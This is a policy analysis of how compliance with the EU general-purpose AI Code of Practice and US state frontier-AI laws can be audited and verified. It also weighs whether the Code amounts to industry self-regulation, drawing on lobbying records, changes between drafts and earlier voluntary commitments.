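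The company can get a lenient result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors independently assess the same borderline safety case, and each has a 40% chance of finding it acceptable. If the company asks all five for a preliminary view and hires one who finds it acceptable, it has a 92% chance of finding such an auditor (1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92). The published report would give that auditor's sincere opinion without mentioning the other auditors' views.

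The way auditors are paid may affect what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the method of payment contributed by itself. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a safety case, so repeat checks might work less well for AI.

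Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to AI companies, and that both sides use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend waiting periods for people moving between auditing and the AI industry. They consider it urgent to explore other ways of paying auditors, though one option, a common fund, would need someone to run it and a rule about who contributes.

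They also propose that governments set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies' accounts. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an auditor tempted to please one client would have to weigh the risk of losing all its clients.

### A checklist for who is responsible

Auditors can check some safety duties without testing a model. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice covers how a signatory divides responsibility for systemic risk among its staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and provides a detailed checklist for its main part, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries.

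A signatory must assign four responsibilities and describe the arrangement in its Safety and Security Framework:

- risk oversight, for example by a committee of the board;
- risk ownership, by managers whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research;
- risk support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer;
- risk assurance, for example by internal auditors.

An auditor can see from the Framework whether each responsibility is assigned to someone, but has to talk to those people to find out whether the assignments hold in practice. If the chief risk officer learned about the last two releases from the company's public announcements, somebody else is probably making the decisions. Meeting minutes and drafts of the Model Report can show whether the officer ever objected and what happened next.

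Signatories must also give these people appropriate resources, including money, staff, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to check because companies record who uses their chips. If a provider promised its safety team 5% of its compute for a quarter, an auditor can look up how much the team got. Deciding whether 5% was appropriate is harder, and would depend on whether the team had to skip tests it considered important.

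The commitment to promote a healthy risk culture is even harder to check. An auditor might ask staff anonymously whether they could delay a release without damaging their careers. A checklist can include this question, but a company could also prepare its staff for it. A more specific checklist makes it easier for two auditors to reach the same answer, but also easier for a company to prepare the paperwork without changing how it makes decisions.

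### Automated compliance checkers

Companies can also use software to check themselves. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 tools that help users work out what the Act requires of them, and studied 12 that were public, popular and up to date with the law. Most are online questionnaires. One of the most popular had about 344,000 visits in May 2026.

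Tao and colleagues invented six cases, such as a tool that ranks job applicants and a company that sells access to a general-purpose model. They entered each case into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They also compared all 12 tools with the articles of the Act. Two people rated each tool separately and then resolved their disagreements.

The reports often assigned a level of risk without establishing the user's role or what exactly the user was assessing. Many of their recommendations repeated the law instead of specifying who should do what. The tools covered the Act's risk categories fairly consistently, but fewer covered duties such as cybersecurity, robustness and data governance. Tao and colleagues concluded that the tools are useful only for early orientation and could give users a false sense of compliance.

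The study is weak evidence of how these tools handle systemic risk. Only one of its six cases involved the provider of a general-purpose model, and none was specifically about the extra duties for the most capable models. But the poor coverage of cybersecurity is a bad sign, since cybersecurity is one of the four duties in Article 55.

Even a tool that covered every article would give an outsider little evidence if it relied on the user's own answers, as most of the 12 tools do. A provider that says its security is adequate will get a good report. Two of the tools examine something directly. COMPL-AI uses a model's benchmark results, and the other analyses documentation. An official with 30 companies' forms to read could use a similar tool to find blank fields and inconsistent numbers, then spend the time saved on the answers that need judgement.

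### Three US state laws

American states have chosen a different mix of publication, reporting and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). In the EU, a developer just above that revenue threshold could face a maximum fine about 15 times as large.

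These laws give the public more access to developers' safety frameworks than the EU's do. Under the Code of Practice, only the AI Office has a right to the complete Safety and Security Framework. In California, anyone can read a developer's published framework, though some details may be redacted, and look for broken commitments when the developer releases its next model. SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so a reader who finds a contradiction may have found a violation.

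SB 53 also addresses some of the issues in dispute in Europe. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law has no equivalent of Article 92, so California can't demand access to a model to test whether a summary is right.

The different deadlines could help regulators check each other's information. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's computers and the incident falls under all three sets of rules. The developer would have 72 hours to tell New York, five days to tell the AI Office if it has signed the Code's safety chapter, and 15 days to tell California. If New York received a report in March and the AI Office received none, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why. This would work only if the regulators could share confidential reports, or at least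 their dates.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The AI Act does not require such audits. The Code requires external evaluation of many models with systemic risk, but testing a model is narrower than auditing the company.

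An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework could approve a company that set itself easy rules. Developers that choose and pay their auditors may also look for lenient ones. A developer that releases a model every two months will release six between annual audits, so the auditor will often be examining decisions about models that customers no longer use. The audit could still show whether the company tends to keep its promises, which is useful to know before its next release.

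## Whether the Code of Practice is self-regulation

An official or auditor who measures a company against the Code of Practice can't be stricter than the Code, so it matters who decided what it requires. Critics call it self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules and polices them. Defenders call it co-regulation, in which industry helps write the rules but the law and a public authority stand behind them. Four tests help to tell the two apart:

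- Who writes the code?
- Who checks whether companies comply?
- What follows a breach?
- What happens to companies that stay out?

Suppose a country's bakers pledge to put less salt in bread. The pledge is self-regulation if the bakers write it, measure the salt themselves, and face no consequences for cheating or not signing. It is mostly a guide to obeying the law if the law already caps salt and an inspector can test any loaf. But the law might require only an "acceptable" amount of salt and let each baker propose what that means. The inspector could then measure the salt perfectly and still not know whether the baker had broken the law.

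### The proposal for "mandatory self-regulation"

In November 2023, a dispute over foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, put the whole AI Act at risk. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), developers would follow industry best practices in writing model cards that explained what their models could and couldn't do. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that sanctions would come only after systematic breaches and an analysis of what had gone wrong.

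The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself, and they opposed "un-tested norms" for the models. Their concern about the norms was reasonable, since nobody had yet regulated such models and a detailed rule could be out of date within a year. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and an official there told Euractiv the paper was "a declaration of war". Critics objected that a developer could sign up to principles and ignore them without penalty.

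In the final talks that December, negotiators kept the idea of codes but wrote the duties into the law, backed by fines. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, describes the outcome as a severe weakening of the rules Parliament had wanted. The outcome was still much stricter than the three governments' proposal. The table compares both with the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

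| Test | White House commitments | Three governments' proposal | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The White House and the companies | Developers' best practices supply the content | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | A governance body could check model cards | The AI Office |
| What follows a breach | Bad publicity | Nothing at first | A possible fine, if the company also broke the Act |
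| What happens to those who stay out | Nothing | Unclear, though the governments called the scheme mandatory | They must show another way of complying with the Act |

### Who wrote the Code

Those who reject the charge that companies wrote the Code usually reply that 13 independent experts wrote it, after hearing from about a thousand participants. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, the AI Office chose these experts as chairs and vice-chairs partly for their independence, which included having no financial interests. The initial consultation drew 427 submissions and the first draft another 354.

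The thousand participants did not have equal access, though. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations but invited only the model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up almost half of the reported invitation list. Everyone else attended large online meetings where they had to submit questions beforehand, couldn't speak unless given a slot, and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

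The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says that providers have separate workshops because the Code is mainly addressed to them. That is reasonable, since they also know best how their models work. But it doesn't explain why the other participants never received the minutes they had been promised, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, or why a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati report that access in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, also heard from experts in the working groups that the process became less transparent around the third draft, although they think the Commission mostly managed it well.

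The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while doing this work. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. In June 2025 the two groups took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

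Access to the drafting matters only if it changed the text. The clearest example concerns large-scale illegal discrimination, which early drafts listed among the risks that every signatory had to assess. Google and Microsoft each argued, in identical wording, that assessing it should be optional, and the third draft made it so. The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the chairs may have had other reasons. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, objected that the Act's own definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The chairs partly reversed course in the final version, telling signatories to consider such harm when they identify risks but leaving discrimination off the list of risks they must always assess.

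The chairs kept external evaluation over strong objections, so they did not simply write down what companies wanted. But companies had something close to a veto even without drafting the code, because a code that nobody signed would have been an embarrassment. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters would give companies "enough to get them to sign".

The third draft of the Code drew largely on companies' existing safety practices and international commitments, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. This made the Code easier to follow, because someone had already tried most of it, but it also meant that the drafters started from what the companies were already willing to do.

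Outsiders can't easily find out how much influence anyone had on the Code. The chairs signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's approval. So although independent people wrote the Code, the public has to take the extent of their independence partly on trust.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

In *GPAI Code of Practice*, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin welcome much of the Code but object that it lets each provider decide which systemic risks are "acceptable". They call this a dangerous sliding scale and point out that the Act contains no such category. Muller took part in drafting the Code as an expert.

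Defenders answer that companies no longer have the final say. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office can demand documents and test models, and that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation. After the summer's break-ins, the EU similarly said the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of fines or bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) argues that this enforcement separates the Code from earlier international pledges, which relied on public pressure. Prović works at the AI Office but warns that success depends on whether the Office can hire enough experts and withstand pressure from the US government.

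This reply works better for checking facts than for setting risk limits. If a provider says it ran a test in March, officials can ask for the logs. But one provider might treat a model as too dangerous if it raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen from 1% to 5%, while another sets the limit at 20%. Both could report honest results and stay below their own limits. The AI Office could verify every number and still have no official limit to hold the second provider to.

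The AI Office could argue that 20% is inadequate under Article 55, but it would have to rely on the law's general wording. It could also compare the two companies, because it receives every signatory's Framework. This would show which provider has the loosest limit, but it wouldn't help if every provider had chosen 20%, which is a real possibility when they all face the same competitive pressure.

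The reply also relies on the AI Office getting to the truth through its right to ask questions, but the Office can't ask about an event it has never heard of, such as the German wiki episode before outsiders found it. Even when a provider reports everything, the Office normally gets the full Model Report only when the model is released. Torchio and Goodger worry that regulators could discover a new danger too late, and want providers to send interim reports earlier.

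### What a breach costs, and what staying out costs

A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code hasn't necessarily broken the law. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show a breach of the Act itself, such as a failure to assess systemic risks. But the signatory could no longer point to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act.

Signing can also reduce a fine. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis written during the drafting, notes that the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that two lawyers at the firm William Fry warned of a two-tier system, in which the Commission would treat signatories who fell short as acting in good faith while others faced immediate legal risk. The lawyers overstated the risk for the first year, when the AI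 Office couldn't enforce the rules against anyone. It is unknown how lenient the Commission will be with signatories now, because the first formal investigations were expected but had not begun by early December 2026.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties as those that do. Meta, for example, announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before there was a final text. Showing that its own methods meet those duties may take more work than following the Code.

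But a company that hasn't signed the Code is bound only by the law itself, which is vague. Meta, which hasn't signed, has no fixed deadline for reporting incidents, and it can argue that its own staff are enough to test its most capable models. If the AI Office disagrees, it has to work through a scheme that only Meta uses, and it has few people to spare for this.

Until July 2026, the Commission had the power to give the Code "general validity". *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares this with German labour law, where the state can extend a wage agreement to employers who never signed it, so that they can't undercut those who did. Lawyers disagreed about whether general validity would have bound AI companies that hadn't signed the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to use the power if companies refused to sign, even for a stricter text. Now that the EU has removed it, the Commission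 will have less leverage over companies that threaten not to sign.

### The complaint that the Code goes too far

Companies made the opposite complaint. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft argued that its requirements went beyond the Act. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called the rules overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous. The US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

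The companies' best example is external evaluation, where the Code asks for more than the Act spells out. Article 55 requires providers to test their models but doesn't require outsiders to do it, and the recital that explains this duty mentions both internal and external testing. A provider that objects can decline to sign, but if declining brings closer scrutiny, the choice isn't entirely free.

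*The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposes separating the commitments that implement the law from those that go beyond it, and promising not to punish companies over the extra ones. Without this protection, a company that volunteers more than the minimum only gives the regulator more to hold against it. But the legal minimum changes over time, because the Act requires evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art. If nearly every leading developer uses outside testers, a company that doesn't may eventually fall short of the law's requirements.

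These complaints of overreach suggest that the industry didn't write its own rules, but they don't prove it, because complaining is easy and may win concessions. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google once claimed it couldn't handle requests under Europe's right to be forgotten, and it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. The changes between drafts are better evidence than anything the companies said about them.

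### How the drafts changed what outsiders can check

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final text in July. The table shows the main changes that affect whether outsiders can check a company's compliance.

| Subject | As proposed | As adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Second draft: possible indicators for many commitments | None |
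| Outside testing before release | First draft: "sufficient" independent testing | Required, with two exemptions |
| Publication of Model Reports | First draft: the reports, with redactions | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Delivery of Model Reports to the AI Office | First draft: before the decision to release | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
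| Delay before outside testers may publish | Second draft: 60 days | Normally at most 30 business days, or about 42 days |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Second draft: no number of days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The performance indicators would have given a checker specific things to look for. One was whether external testers got access to a released model within 30 days of asking. Another was whether the company published its Model Report within five days of release, which anyone could have checked by comparing the two dates. A third was how a company's Framework compared with those of similar providers in rigour, breadth and depth, which might have helped the AI Office with the problem of companies setting their own limits.

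Some of the proposed indicators were poor. One was whether a company's assessment of its own Framework "yields a positive result", which a company could achieve by assessing itself leniently. The chairs had called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they removed all the indicators, tightened the reporting commitments, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version. Better reporting helps the AI Office, but the public lost some simple, useful checks.

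In the second draft, the chairs limited external evaluation to cases where the provider lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself or couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market. They explained that some participants wanted stricter rules while others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, and that providers feared outside testing would in effect become an approval requirement. The third draft made it harder for providers to exclude themselves, which the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed. A company can no longer avoid outside testing of a new kind of model just because it has a capable safety team.

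The publication requirements grew steadily weaker. By the second draft, a provider could publish a system card in place of the Model Report. The chairs wrote that providers had found publishing the reports overly burdensome and beyond what the Act requires. In the final text, the chairs kept only the duty to publish a summary where necessary.

Torchio and Goodger list two further losses: the whistleblower protections and the assessments of whether a Framework is adequate. The second loss is partial because signatories still review their Frameworks at least once a year, though under the second draft companies would have done so every six months.

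The changes set firm deadlines for incident reports and let outside testers publish sooner, so they did not weaken every part of the Code. Companies mostly gained privacy. The AI Office still receives the evidence, but the public sees much less of it. The Code therefore depends more on whether the AI Office can verify what it receives.

### What became of earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded each company's public disclosures against a detailed scoring scheme based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, scored lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over half.

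The companies did worst on securing their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54% (16 × 17 / 5). A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence either way, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights and have good reasons not to describe its defences. The researchers also couldn't show that the promises changed anything, because the scores don't measure what the companies would have done without them.

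They drew a narrower conclusion, which the evidence supports well. The companies made their promises in public, but nobody set up a way to monitor them, and much of the wording was too vague to establish what would count as keeping a promise. More than two years later, it was often impossible to tell whether a company had kept its promises. The Code, by contrast, is monitored by the AI Office and is far more specific. But where it uses words such as "adequate" and "acceptable", it is also too vague to establish what would count as compliance.

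At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that would define intolerable risks, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind in 2025. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists, but the count doesn't show whether the limits were sensible or whether companies kept to them, and no public authority had the job of finding out. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, critics could only object. The Code at least requires a signatory to send the AI Office its new Framework and explain the changes.

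The EU's code on disinformation has the longest record. Online platforms first signed it in 2018 as self-regulation, and critics soon complained that nobody could enforce it. In 2020 the Commission found that platforms had applied it unevenly and that it lacked indicators to measure progress. A stronger version in 2022 added indicators and regular reports, but Twitter left the following year. In July 2025 the code became part of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits. These audits now cover the promises the platforms made under the code.

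The disinformation code took almost seven years to go from a voluntary pledge to audited commitments. The Code of Practice had legal backing from the start, which the disinformation code did not, but it lacks the indicators and yearly audits that the disinformation code later acquired. An audit can show that a platform kept its promises without showing that the promises reduced disinformation, but it would still give the AI Office a source of evidence besides the company itself.

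*The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes how European lawmakers used to distrust codes of conduct, which had a stronger tradition in Britain, but came to accept them as technology changed faster than legislation. The closest precedent it gives is the EU's data protection law, under which industry bodies draft codes that companies can use to show compliance. Independent experts drafted the AI Code, so on the first test it is further from self-regulation than the data protection codes are.

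### Whether the criticism fits safety better than transparency

A common view is that the criticism of the Code as self-regulation applies more to its safety duties than to its transparency duties. Companies help define what is safe enough, whereas a template sets out what a provider must disclose.

The training data summary supports this view best. The Commission wrote the template outside the Code, and every provider must use it, whether or not it signed the Code. The summaries are public, and a provider that doesn't publish one breaks the law. By all four tests, this isn't self-regulation. The Model Documentation Form comes close to the same result. The chairs introduced it in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to put everything a provider must record in one place, and a provider can't omit its training compute on the grounds that it's unimportant.

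But a fixed template doesn't guarantee that companies will fill it in, as the missing and incomplete training data summaries show. The Form also does little to inform the public. CAIDP, an American policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft required providers to disclose little to the public beyond their contact details.

Copyright is a bigger problem for the common view. The copyright duties are among the basic ones that apply to every provider, yet a participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The third draft replaced a duty to investigate the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. According to lawyers at William Fry, the final Code dropped even the weaker duty, although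 it became stricter about crawling websites known for piracy. A provider can therefore follow the copyright chapter and still train on someone else's dataset without looking into its origins.

Some safety commitments are as definite as a requirement to fill in a form. A signatory that reports its model's involvement in a death three weeks after learning of it has missed the 10-day deadline, regardless of any judgement about acceptable risk.

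So the criticism is strongest where the Code lets a company decide how much is enough. That happens more often in the safety chapter, where the stakes are also higher, but requiring "reasonable efforts" on copyright leaves the same kind of gap. The Commission is next due to review the Code by 2027, and it could then close some of these gaps with dates and numbers, for example by bringing back the 30-day limit for giving outside testers access.

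It is harder to set a standard for acceptable risk, but the Commission could set a minimum, such as a level of help with biological weapons above which no provider may release a model without specified safeguards. Companies would probably object to an untested norm, as France, Germany and Italy did in 2023. They would have a point, because nobody can yet measure precisely how much a model helps with such weapons. But the same uncertainty affects the limits that companies now set for themselves, and a public limit would at least let the AI Office say when a company had crossed it.
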